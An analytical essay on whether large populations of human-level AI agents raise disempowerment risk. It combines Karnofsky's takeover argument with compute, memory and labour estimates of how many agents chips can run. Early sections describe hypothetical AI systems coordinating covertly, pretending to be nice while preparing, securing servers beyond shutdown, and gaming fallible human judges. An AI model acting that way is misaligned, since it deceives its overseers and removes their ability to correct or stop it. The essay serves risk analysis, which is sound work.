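# How the number of AI agents relative to humans bears on disempowerment risk

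## The argument from numbers and the terms it uses

The argument from numbers concerns AI systems that are only about as intelligent as people but extremely numerous, whereas the best-known warnings about losing control to AI concern systems far more intelligent than people. Holden Karnofsky set out the argument in June 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes. He argued that if AI systems with ordinary human skills became roughly as numerous as people and coordinated against them, they could defeat civilization. By "defeat" he literally meant that the AI systems could kill people, enslave them or contain them by force. He asked readers to imagine another planet with a fast-growing population of highly skilled humans, about as large as Earth's, who were trying to bring down civilization on Earth using only the internet.

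Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, put the point more bluntly a year later in an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2023) published as *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*. One can make the entire case for extreme concern, he said, while assuming that no AI ever becomes smarter than a human: "They could be equally capable, and there could be more of them." His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, regretted that people raising the alarm, himself included, had dwelt on superintelligence and neglected what he called "super-numerousness". (Karnofsky also reminded listeners that he is married to the president of the AI company Anthropic.)

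The older argument rests on how intelligent a machine is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who made the argument at book length, begins by comparing humans with other animals. Other species have stronger muscles or sharper claws, "but we have cleverer brains", in the words of the Oxford Martin School's page on *Superintelligence* (2014), and the fate of the gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. A machine that surpassed human brains in general intelligence would put people in the gorillas' position. Bostrom's takeover scenario needs only one such machine. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists six abilities the machine could use: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. Each counts as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities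 of the rest of civilization. In the scenario, the machine improves itself until its abilities reach that level, prepares in secret while pretending to be nice, and then acts openly.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed the step from intelligence to power. He pointed out that brains grew a great deal before humans appeared without a comparable gain in power, and suggested that a supercomputer might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse. Karnofsky's contribution was to rest the whole case for alarm on numbers, which avoids this step. His argument doesn't depend on what it would mean to be vastly smarter than a person, and everyone has some idea of what a hundred million competent people can do. But he still needs a step from more minds to more power, which can also fail. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet.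 A person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel finish only a bit sooner than one. Bostrom had already recognized that numbers could be a source of power. One of his forms of superintelligence is "collective", made up of many smaller intellects, and he noted that digital minds could be duplicated at will and might have well-aligned goals as a result.

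### The five premises

Karnofsky did not number his steps, but the conclusion needs all of these:

1. Once somebody has built a human-level AI system, people can run it many times over, in numbers that bear comparison with the human population.
2. Each copy can do what a skilled person can do when working remotely from a computer.
3. Enough of the copies have aims that lead them to try to disempower people.
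4. Those copies can coordinate with one another, and can hold back until joint action has a real chance.
5. They can get hold of money, property and servers that people cannot shut down, and can build up their strength from there.

Karnofsky supports these premises unevenly. He calculates that the hardware used to train the system could run several hundred million copies for a year. He stipulates the premise about skill, since the AI he has in mind has no body but has the full range of a remote worker's abilities. He includes the premise about resources safe from shutdown to answer the obvious objection that people could unplug the servers, and he discusses how AI systems might secure a base in a long appendix. He gives much less support for the premise about coordination. He likens hostile AI systems to a population on the eve of a civil war, which mostly avoids isolated, doomed attacks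 until it sees an opening, and he remarks in a footnote that AI systems could open email accounts and write to each other. This explains how AI systems could coordinate, but he assumes that they would be willing to.

Karnofsky also openly asks the reader to suppose that "for some weird reason" humans keep designing AI systems that work together to overthrow them, and he leaves whether or why that would happen to later posts. The essay therefore argues only that a large population of human-level AI systems could defeat humanity if it tried. Someone who thinks such an attempt very unlikely can accept the whole argument without being very worried. Karnofsky would disagree with that reaction. He points out that hardly anything in the world could end civilization if it tried, and he thinks anyone who builds such a thing owes the rest of us a reason to believe it is safe. That demand seems fair,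 but it shifts the burden of proof without showing that AI systems would make the attempt.

Karnofsky defended the premise in a later Cold Takes essay, *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*. Developers train AI systems largely by trial and error, and human judges, who are sometimes wrong, often decide which answers to reinforce. The rules "answer truthfully" and "give the answer the judge will think correct" do equally well when the judge is right, but only the second does well when the judge is wrong, so training favours it over many rounds. An ambitious system with an unintended aim like this would have reason to gather power and keep people from switching it off, since both help with almost any aim. Karnofsky assumes throughout that developers take no specific countermeasures. Even if he is right, he has explained only how each system might come to have an aim its developers did not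 want. Showing that millions of systems would have the same aim, or would work together, requires a further argument.

### What the words mean

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, which determine how the model behaves. It takes a great deal of compute, which means both computing hardware and the amount of calculation it performs. Running the finished model is called inference. A single session of inference uses a tiny fraction of the compute that training does, which makes it affordable to run large numbers of sessions. A copy is one running session of a model. All copies of a model share the same weights, so starting another takes more hardware but no more training. The AI population is the number of copies running at the same time.

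An AI agent is a running copy of a model that plans and carries out tasks with limited human direction, using tools such as a web browser or a payment account. A copy that answers one question and stops is hardly an agent.

The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, concedes in a footnote that it is unclear how to tell one AI system from another, and hence how to count them. Writers who build mathematical models have to choose a counting rule, and their rules differ. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, count active systems rather than machines, processes or individual requests to a model. They count a controller and the subagents it delegates work to as one unit when they act as one system. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, count hardware instead. They define an "AI instance" as a fixed quantity of compute,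 enough to run one copy of a reference model, so one large model in use may count as several instances.

Both pairs of authors mention that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. Counted as sessions, that is a population of 10,000. If the agents worked in groups of a hundred, each under one controller, Crawley and Tanaka's rule would give a hundred. If each agent took four times the compute of the reference model, Lo and Zhao's rule would give 40,000. (The group size and the multiple are invented; the range they produce is the point.)

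An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that conflict with what its developers and users intend. The word implies no malice. In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* Karnofsky compares an AI's aim to the way the chess computer Deep Blue aimed for checkmate. Deep Blue calculated which moves fitted a plan ending in checkmate, without wanting anything the way a person wants food. An assistant told to buy a great television at a great price could similarly calculate that deceiving the seller is a good move.

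Disempowerment means humanity's lasting loss of the ability to decide its own future. It can happen by force or by gradual displacement, as people hand over more work and decisions to AI systems. A takeover, the case Karnofsky has in mind, is disempowerment that AI systems bring about deliberately, against human resistance. Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment: domination, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, in which people lose the capacity to build flourishing lives; and disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the shape of civilization. The definition used here is closest to disenfranchisement.

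Bales also points out that arguments about AI power can confuse power to do things with power over others. A researcher who gets rich by finding a cure for cancer gains a great deal of power to do things, and the patients lose nothing. Similarly, Karnofsky describes a huge AI population gaining power to do things through a "virtual economy" that rivals the human one, but this alone doesn't imply that humans are disempowered. They would be if the AI systems took resources that people need, or used their wealth to control people or to steer civilization without them. Karnofsky's argument depends on the AI systems' hostile aim to establish that they would do so, which is another reason it matters that he assumed that aim.

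### Four ratios

The ratio of AIs to people can mean at least four things. The first is the number of AI copies compared with the number of people. The second is the hours that copies work compared with the hours that people work, which gives a different ratio because software doesn't need sleep. The third compares output, and its natural unit is the human-equivalent worker, which is the amount of AI activity that does as much of a given kind of work as one full-time person. The fourth compares hostile AI systems with everyone able to resist them, including any AI systems that remain on the human side.

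Suppose an island has 1,000 adults, who each work 40 hours a week, and a data centre that runs 10,000 copies of an AI agent day and night. Copies repeat each other's work, fail at tasks and wait for replies, so one copy finishes only as much work in an hour as a person does in three minutes. One copy in a hundred is hostile to the islanders, and the rest would help them against the hostile ones.

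| Ratio | The two sides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copies to people | 10,000 copies; 1,000 people | 10 to 1 |
| AI hours to human hours, per week | 1,680,000 hours; 40,000 hours | 42 to 1 |
| AI output to human output | 2,100 human-equivalent workers; 1,000 workers | 2.1 to 1 |
| Hostile AIs to everyone able to resist | 100 copies; 1,000 people and 9,900 copies | 1 to 109 |

The AI systems outnumber the islanders ten to one, but the defenders outnumber the hostile copies by more than a hundred to one, which is the ratio that matters in a fight. The ratio of AI systems to islanders is about 1,090 times the ratio of hostile copies to defenders, and the ratio of hours is nearly 4,600 times it.

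Now suppose the hostility comes from a flaw in the weights that all 10,000 copies share. This would be a correlated failure, in which many copies go wrong in the same way at the same time because they share weights or training. The islanders then face 10,000 hostile copies with no AI help, and the odds change from 109 to 1 in their favour to 10 to 1 against them, even though the number of copies is the same.

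Karnofsky can use a single ratio because the four ratios roughly coincide under his premises. The AI systems have human-level skill, so their output is roughly proportional to the hours they work, and they share a hostile aim, so they are all on one side. He answers the objection that rival companies and governments would each have AI, and so balance one another, by saying that "what matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans". That is correct if the AI systems all differ from humans in their goals and are willing to coordinate. Otherwise, the total is little help in predicting who would win.

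Lo and Zhao separate size from direction in an equation. They write ν for the number of AI instances divided by the number of people, and they set the growth rate of the human population at

γ + Λ(ν) × [ f β₊ − (1 − f) β₋ ]

Here γ is the growth rate without AI, f is the share of AI instances that act to benefit people, and β₊ and β₋ measure how much good the beneficial activity does and how much harm the rest does. The function Λ rises with ν, so more AI systems per person magnify whatever is in the square brackets, and f determines whether that is a gain or a loss. The bracket turns negative once f drops below β₋ / (β₊ + β₋). For example, if harmful activity does three times as much harm as beneficial activity does good, people lose from AI activity when fewer than three quarters of the instances act to benefit them. Lo and Zhao assume this form and do not estimate it from data, so it is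 best read as a precise statement of the idea that the number of AI systems alone does not determine the outcome.

Parity, the point at which AI systems match the human workforce, also depends on which ratio is used. On the island, AI hours equal human hours at 238 copies, and the number of copies equals the number of workers at 1,000. The copies do as much work as the islanders at about 4,760. Between 1,000 and about 4,760 copies, the island has more AI copies than workers, but people still do most of the work.

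## How many AI agents the available chips can run

Karnofsky's first premise concerns how many copies of a human-level AI system people could run. Checking it takes one division:

AI population = available compute ÷ compute needed to run one copy

Most people who have tried to estimate the number of future AI systems use some version of this formula, and their answers range from hundreds of thousands to billions because they use different inputs. The available compute might be one developer's training cluster or every AI chip on Earth. The compute per copy depends on how large the model is, how fast the copy works and how much earlier text it has to keep in memory. Chips that run a million copies at one speed can run roughly two million at half that speed, so an estimate of the number of copies is hard to interpret unless it also gives their speed.

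### Reusing the training hardware

Karnofsky took his available compute from the training hardware, which is free to run copies once training ends. He supposed that training a human-level system takes 10³⁰ operations (single steps of arithmetic) and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second:

10³⁰ operations ÷ 10¹⁴ operations per second = 10¹⁶ seconds

This is a little over 300 million years of running time. A developer could use it to run 300 million copies for one year, equal to about 6% of a world working-age population of 5 billion.

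The result is in copy-years, so the number of copies that can run at once depends on how long the training took. If the hardware took a year to perform 10³⁰ operations, it can run about 300 million copies at once. If it took only 100 days, which is closer to normal for large models, the hardware must be 3.65 times as fast and can run nearly 1.2 billion. Karnofsky's figure is therefore on the low side given his inputs, but the inputs are guesses. If a copy needs 10¹⁵ operations per second, a common estimate for the human brain, his 300 million falls to 30 million.

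Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, did the same kind of calculation for an existing model, OpenAI's GPT-4. He assumed that training it took 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days, which implies hardware capable of 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Models like GPT-4 read and write text in tokens, which average about three quarters of a word. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, and parameters are the numbers that make up the model's weights. Davidson put GPT-4 at about 500 billion parameters, so each token would take 10¹² operations and the hardware could produce 3 million tokens per second. At 10 tokens per second per copy, OpenAI could have run 300,000 copies of GPT-4 at once.

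Davidson expected the number of copies to grow tenfold with each new generation, to 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6. He assumed that each generation would have ten times the parameters and learn from ten times the data. Training compute is proportional to parameters multiplied by data, so it rises a hundredfold, while the compute needed to run a copy is proportional to parameters alone and rises tenfold. The number of copies depends on the ratio of the two, so it grows in proportion to the training data.

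OpenAI doesn't seem to have built GPT-5 according to Davidson's rule. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in October 2025 that GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion parameters for each token, whereas the rule implies 5 trillion. Using fewer parameters takes less compute per token, so the same chips can run more copies. However, newer models often write many tokens of reasoning before they answer, so 10 tokens per second no longer gives the working speed Davidson had in mind.

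The training cluster is also the smallest plausible figure for available compute. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI had hardware equal to about 1.1 million H100s (an NVIDIA chip that analysts use as a unit of compute) and was already using 44% of it to run models. Other companies own chips too, and a system that could do a professional's job would earn enough for its developer to rent many of them. The formula could therefore reasonably include all the world's AI chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, so counting the whole world's compute instead of theirs would multiply the number of AI agents by three to five. The global figure is the better choice if every advanced system might turn on people, but if the danger is a flaw in one model's weights, only the chips that could run that model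 count.

### Counting tokens

Nobody knows how many operations a day's work takes, so operations are a poor unit for counting workers. Epoch AI instead estimated how many tokens OpenAI's models produce in a day and divided that by the number of tokens equivalent to a human workday.

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily token total in two ways. The first used computing capacity. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100 equivalents for running models, enough for around 10²⁵ operations a day at realistic efficiency. GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so those chips could process between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. The second used ChatGPT's traffic of around 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens a message, plus a quarter more for developers who connect their own software to the model, the total is 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI's median estimate was 19 trillion.

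Converting tokens to workers is much harder. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens over an eight-hour day, so 19 trillion tokens would supply about 80 million workers. But on software tasks from the evaluation group METR that take a skilled person an hour, GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens. An eight-hour day of work would then take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and 19 trillion tokens would supply only 2.4 to 24 million workers.

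The 80 million figure assumes that a GPT-5 token gets as much done as a token's worth of human thought. At 380 words a minute, a person thinks through 30,000 tokens an hour. By that measure, GPT-5 uses between 3 and 33 times as many tokens as a person to reach the same result on METR's tasks. But Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking would take. The number of "workers" a data centre can run therefore depends on the job, and it can rise without any new chips if a new model needs fewer tokens.

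Epoch AI combined the two conversions to get a median estimate of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Even the top of that wide interval is far below parity with humans, at less than a tenth of the world's workforce. The estimate also covers only the tasks GPT-5 could do, and in 2025 it could not do most jobs.

Comparing the same hardware with the brain gives a much lower number. If each brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, 10²⁵ operations a day is enough for about 115,000 workers, some 60 times fewer than 7 million. (Epoch AI puts the gap at around 500 times, which doesn't fit its own figures.) Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ operations a second gives a little over a million. Estimates based on the brain could easily be too high or too low by a factor of a hundred, and the method provides no way to detect such an error.

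### Counting memory

An agent on a long task needs a record, called the KV cache, of everything it has read and written so far, so that the model doesn't have to process the whole history again for each new token. Copies of an agent on the same chips can share one set of weights, but each copy needs its own cache.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reports that the weights of Kimi K2.6, a large model anyone can download, take up 500 gigabytes, and that the cache for a session with 8,000 tokens of text takes up 280 megabytes. A rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200 chips has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory, so it can hold the weights and about 46,000 such sessions. The number of agents that fit falls quickly as each one's context grows. A coding agent with 128,000 tokens of context needs about 4.5 gigabytes of cache, so the same rack has room for fewer than 2,900. These are upper limits based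 on memory alone, and computing speed can lower them.

Agents strain memory more than chatbots do because they reuse the same long history at every step. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) says limited memory capacity helps explain why some chips' calculating units and memory connections are both underused. Operators can move caches of this history to slower memory or solid-state drives, and SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, describes long conversations that force them to do so. But a session stored on a drive isn't running, and reloading it takes time.

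*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), a summary of a longer Epoch AI report, bases its estimate on the supply of high-bandwidth memory. AI chips need this fast memory, so its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. Li and Bye took projected shipments from 2025 through 2027, calculated how many chips like NVIDIA's GB300 they would allow, and multiplied by the number of agents that one such chip can run at once. They count each continuously running session of a model like those behind the coding tools Claude Code and Codex as one agent. For frontier models (the most capable ones available), they estimate 33 to 171 million agents at once, the same range that Epoch AI gives for the full report.

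Li and Bye convert agents to full-time workers by comparing hours worked. An agent that runs all 168 hours of the week works as many hours as 4.2 employees with 40-hour weeks (168 ÷ 40 = 4.2). Multiplying both ends of the range by 4.2 gives about 140 million to 700 million full-time workers. For comparison, Li and Bye cite an estimate of 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

With DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient Chinese model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, working as many hours as 8 billion full-time workers. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, presents nearly 2 billion as the upper bound. Li and Bye treat the model as the economical alternative to frontier models, but NVIDIA, which uses it to demonstrate its chips, describes it as representing "the class of frontier models powering today's most capable agents". The label matters because Li and Bye's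 figure for this model is 11 to 58 times their figure for frontier models, and NVIDIA, as a chip maker, has an interest in the more flattering description.

NVIDIA's results come from a benchmark that replays real coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per GB300 chip. Dividing 1.9 billion agents by 57.5 gives about 33 million chips. If those chips ran 33 to 171 million frontier agents instead, each would run between one and five. This rough check assumes that Li and Bye used a similar serving rate.

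A second check uses token speeds. Epoch AI calculated that the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could serve 500 million output tokens per second from Kimi K2.6 in sessions with 128,000 tokens of history. At 35 tokens per second each, that would be about 14 million simultaneous sessions. Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year, and two years of that growth would bring the total to about 165 million sessions by the end of 2027. That is near the top of Li and Bye's range, which seems about right because Kimi K2.6 is somewhat smaller than frontier models.

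Both methods assume that the chips only run agents. Companies also need them for training and experiments, and Li and Bye warn that delays in building data centres could keep some of the hardware offline. In a separate revenue calculation, they assume that only 20% of the compute serves paying customers. If the same share ran agents, there would be 7 to 34 million frontier agents, working as many hours as about 28 to 144 million full-time workers. The low end of that range is well below the number of knowledge workers in the US.

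### Copies that work faster than people

Several well-known forecasts predict fewer copies running at much higher speeds. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that the hardware used to train a powerful model could run "millions of instances of it", each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and tied the number of copies to the size of the clusters that companies were expected to have by about 2027. To support the speed estimate, he noted that models could already read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20 seconds. One million copies at 10 times human speed would be equivalent to 10 million at human speed, and several million at 100 times would be equivalent to hundreds of millions.

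Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had reached a similar total in *Situational Awareness* that June. He expected "perhaps 100 million human-equivalents", which would soon work more than ten times faster than people. His estimate assumes that efficiency gains will offset the growth in model size and keep the cost per token roughly flat. Davidson assumed the cost would rise tenfold with each generation, which largely explains why his numbers are lower.

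*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. Its hardware supplement, the *Compute Forecast*, projects that by the end of 2027 the leading company will use only 6% of its compute to run about 1 million superintelligent copies, each thinking at 50 times human speed. That equals the thinking time of 50 million copies at human speed. The multiple depends on how fast people are assumed to think. The forecast equates 50 times human speed with 500 words per second, which implies that people think at 10 words per second. Epoch AI's baseline is 380 words per minute, or a little over 6 per second, which would make the same copies about 80 times as fast as people. Kokotajlo and colleagues have since explained that, when they published, 2027 was their most likely year for human-level AI, but their median dates were somewhat later.

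A million copies running at 50 times human speed finish a task sooner than 50 million running at human speed when each step has to wait for the one before, because the extra slow copies are mostly idle.

The table compares these estimates with the number of humans. Multiplying the number of copies by their speed and by 4.2 gives the equivalent number of full-time workers. The token estimate is already in workers. The human figures are the 100 million US knowledge workers that Li and Bye cite, and round numbers of 3.6 billion for the world's labour force and 8.2 billion for its population.

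| Estimate | Copies at once | Copies as share of world population | Equivalent in full-time workers | Share of US knowledge workers | Share of world labour force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, hypothetical human-level system | 300 million | 4% | 1.3 billion | 1,300% | 35% |
| Davidson, GPT-4 | 300,000 | 0.004% | 1.3 million | 1.3% | 0.04% |
| Epoch AI, OpenAI's hardware in 2025 | no estimate | no estimate | 7 million (0.4 to 300 million) | 7% | 0.2% |
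| AI 2027, one company at the end of 2027 | 1 million | 0.01% | 210 million | 210% | 6% |
| Li and Bye, frontier models on chips shipped through 2027 | 33–171 million | 0.4–2% | 140–700 million | 140–700% | 4–19% |
| Li and Bye, cheaper model on the same chips | 1.9 billion | 23% | 8 billion | 8,000% | 220% |

In no row do copies outnumber people. The hours are a different matter, since frontier agents alone could put in more than all US knowledge workers by the end of 2027. For agents to pass the hours of the whole world's workforce, a little under half of the chips would have to run the cheaper model. (Whether an hour of an agent's time is worth an hour of a person's is a separate question, and the answer is probably worse for cheap models.)

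### How many agents are running now

All of these figures describe what chips could do. Nobody seems to have published a count of the agents running at a given moment, so the evidence of how many are running is indirect and mostly measured in tokens.

The analysis firm Exponential View estimates that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, which Epoch AI converts to about 5 billion per second. Models read most of these tokens and write the rest. If they read 8 tokens for each one they write, Epoch AI's ratio for general use, they write about 560 million per second. If they read 25, as coding agents tend to, they write about 190 million. If each session writes 35 tokens per second, which Epoch AI takes as the slowest speed users find acceptable, between 5 million and 16 million sessions would be writing at any moment.

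The estimate may be too high because it includes chatbots and search summaries, which are hardly agents, or too low because it misses agents that are waiting for a program to finish. But it suggests an AI population in the millions or low tens of millions in early 2026, below the bottom of Li and Bye's range for the end of 2027.

On the same assumptions, the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could apparently have produced about 30 times as many tokens from a model of Kimi K2.6's size. Much of this extra capacity was probably unavailable, because companies also need chips for training and their best models are larger than Kimi K2.6. Users of those models ran into shortages. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic made subscribers use up their session limits faster at peak hours, and that OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, while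 the number of developers using Codex rose to four million a week.

On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens and humans used 1.4 trillion (Downing, 2026, *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*). Agents' share is probably lower among ordinary ChatGPT users, because OpenRouter's customers are mostly people who build software. Agents also spend most of their tokens rereading what they have already seen, so using five times as many tokens means doing much less than five times as much work.

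Inside a single technology company, AI output may already be close to human output. Epoch AI cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which it converts to roughly 1 million output tokens per employee per day. Based on METR's tasks, a human workday is equivalent to 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so Meta's AI use would equal the work of 0.125 to 1.25 people per employee. An estimate based on the speed of human thought would put it at about four. The METR rate comes from GPT-5 on software tasks and may not apply to the models Meta's staff used, and some of the tokens surely went to unneeded work. Still, a ratio near one to one is plausible for a company like Meta, well before the world as a whole reaches a similar ratio.

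### How fast capacity is growing, and what limits it

According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times while raw compute grew only 2.6 times. The figures differ because the capacity measure, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second, and recent chips have become much better at serving agents. In the benchmark that NVIDIA led, a GB300 ran 57.5 agents, while an H200, from the previous generation, ran 1.4.

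Capacity that grows 4.6 times a year doubles every five and a half months, while the human workforce barely grows. Li and Bye's frontier agents would cover between 4% and 19% of the world's working hours at the end of 2027. If capacity kept growing 4.6 times a year after that, agents would match the working hours of the world's human workforce between early 2029 and early 2030. At 2.6 times a year, they would do so between late 2029 and mid-2031. These dates assume that every chip runs agents and that frontier models don't come to need more computing power to run, and either assumption could easily be wrong. With growth this fast, a fivefold error in the number of agents in 2027 would move the date by only one or two years.

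The number of agents of a fixed ability could grow even faster. Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Part of that fall comes from better chips, so multiplying it by the growth in chip capacity would count those gains twice. The falling cost does mean that agents as good as today's best should be cheap to run in large numbers within a year or two, even if the frontier models of that time are not.

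Memory is the most immediate limit on this growth. Li and Bye's figure for 2027 is essentially a forecast of memory shipments, and Downing links the growth of agents' caches to an existing memory shortage. Power may be the next limit. Artificial Analysis ranks systems in its benchmark mainly by agents per megawatt, and its *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) calls this the most important measure when power is scarce. The GB300 system reached 61,400 agents per megawatt with DeepSeek V4 Pro. At that rate, 1.9 billion agents would draw about 31 gigawatts, roughly the output of 30 large nuclear reactors. The same chips could run far fewer frontier agents, so a much smaller population of them would need about as much power.

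Funding also limits how fast chip production can grow. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year and thinks that faster growth in chip production would require dramatic changes in the economy. OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded faster than the world's stock of chips by taking a larger share of it, which can't continue once they have most of it. After that, the number of agents they run can grow only as fast as chip production and efficiency allow. Chip production is still growing fast, though more slowly than in 2023. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a doubling time of nine months for the computing power sold each quarter.

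Customer demand for this many agents is the hardest part to forecast. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected a shortage, because demand for tokens seemed to be growing about tenfold a year and supply only 3.4-fold. At those rates, if supply were ten times demand today, demand would catch up in a little over two years. By October, Li and Bye were raising the possibility of a glut. They calculated that if a fifth of the compute in their estimate served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Even if leading developers' revenue kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Prices would probably have to fall a long way for customers to use that much compute. If they didn't use it, enough chips to run millions of agents would be spare, either idle or doing something less valuable.

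## How much work a given number of agents can do

Karnofsky could infer the copies' power from their number because he stipulated that each has the skills of a good remote worker. Nobody can stipulate that for real agents, so their number alone doesn't determine how much work they can do. A million agents might do as much as several million people, since they work nights and weekends, or as much as a few thousand, if most of their output has to be discarded.

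### From copies to effective labour

Effective labour is the amount of work a group of agents gets done, measured in human-equivalent workers. It is the product of four numbers:

effective labour = copies × hours × speed × share of work good enough to use

Hours are relative to a person's 40-hour week, and speed is relative to a person doing the same task. Take a firm that runs 1,000 copies to do its bookkeeping (all the figures are invented). If the copies run day and night, each puts in 4.2 times as many hours as a person, so the running total is 4,200. But they spend half that time waiting for clients to answer questions, which cuts the total to 2,100. A copy takes 90 minutes over a job that would take a bookkeeper an hour, so its speed is two thirds and the total falls to 1,400. Finally, the firm can use only 60% of the results. The 1,000 copies do the work of 840 bookkeepers. (Bookkeepers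 make mistakes too, so a fairer comparison would also discount the human side a little.)

Because the factors multiply, small gains in several of them can produce a large gain in total work. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes per task and the later GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes. The score rose by only seven points, but each copy went from roughly 0.5 successful tasks an hour to 1.1, so the same number of copies would do about twice as much work.

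The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that customers can run Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 2.5 times its normal speed if they pay double for each token. An hour at the fast speed therefore costs five times as much as an hour at the normal speed. If the prices reflect the hardware used, chips that could run five normal copies can run only one fast copy, which does half as much work as the five combined. A developer would accept that loss only for work that can't be divided among the five.

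The formula also gives useless work a value of zero, but its value can be negative because people spend time checking it. Suppose a person needs 15 minutes to check an agent's attempt at an hour-long task. Checking 100 attempts takes 25 hours. If 60 of them are good, the agents save 60 hours of work, for a net gain of 35 hours. If only 20 are good, the firm has a net loss of five hours.

The share of tasks that agents complete correctly depends heavily on how long the tasks are. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, and can't repair its mistakes, completes 36% of 20-step tasks and fewer than 1% of 100-step tasks.

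### What current models can finish

METR measures how success falls with the length of a task. Its staff estimate how long a human expert takes over each of many tasks, mostly in software, and then see which ones a model can do. As described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they fit a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, and β measures how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured in the person's working time, and the model may take much more or much less. A long horizon doesn't imply reliability. If β were 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed on 96% of one-hour tasks, but less than 80% of the time on tasks longer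 than about seven hours.

The best public models have now reached that horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and it is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of around seven months for 2019 to 2025.

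The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), reran METR's analysis with allowance for errors in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but an error as large as the usual difference between two people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, the 27-hour figure could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Human times are least certain for long tasks, because few people have the patience to be timed on them. For the version of the test used at the start of 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

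The same proportional increase in task length doesn't always bring the same increase in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling in length, so recent doublings of AI time horizons probably represent more progress than some of the early ones did.

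A larger doubt is whether software tasks with checkable answers resemble other work. METR's November tests included tasks that call for judgement, such as designing new evaluations for AI. METR's researchers found none of the models' evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, and that on coding and optimization they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. So one copy of a model may do the work of more than one person in programming but contribute almost nothing to choosing a research direction.

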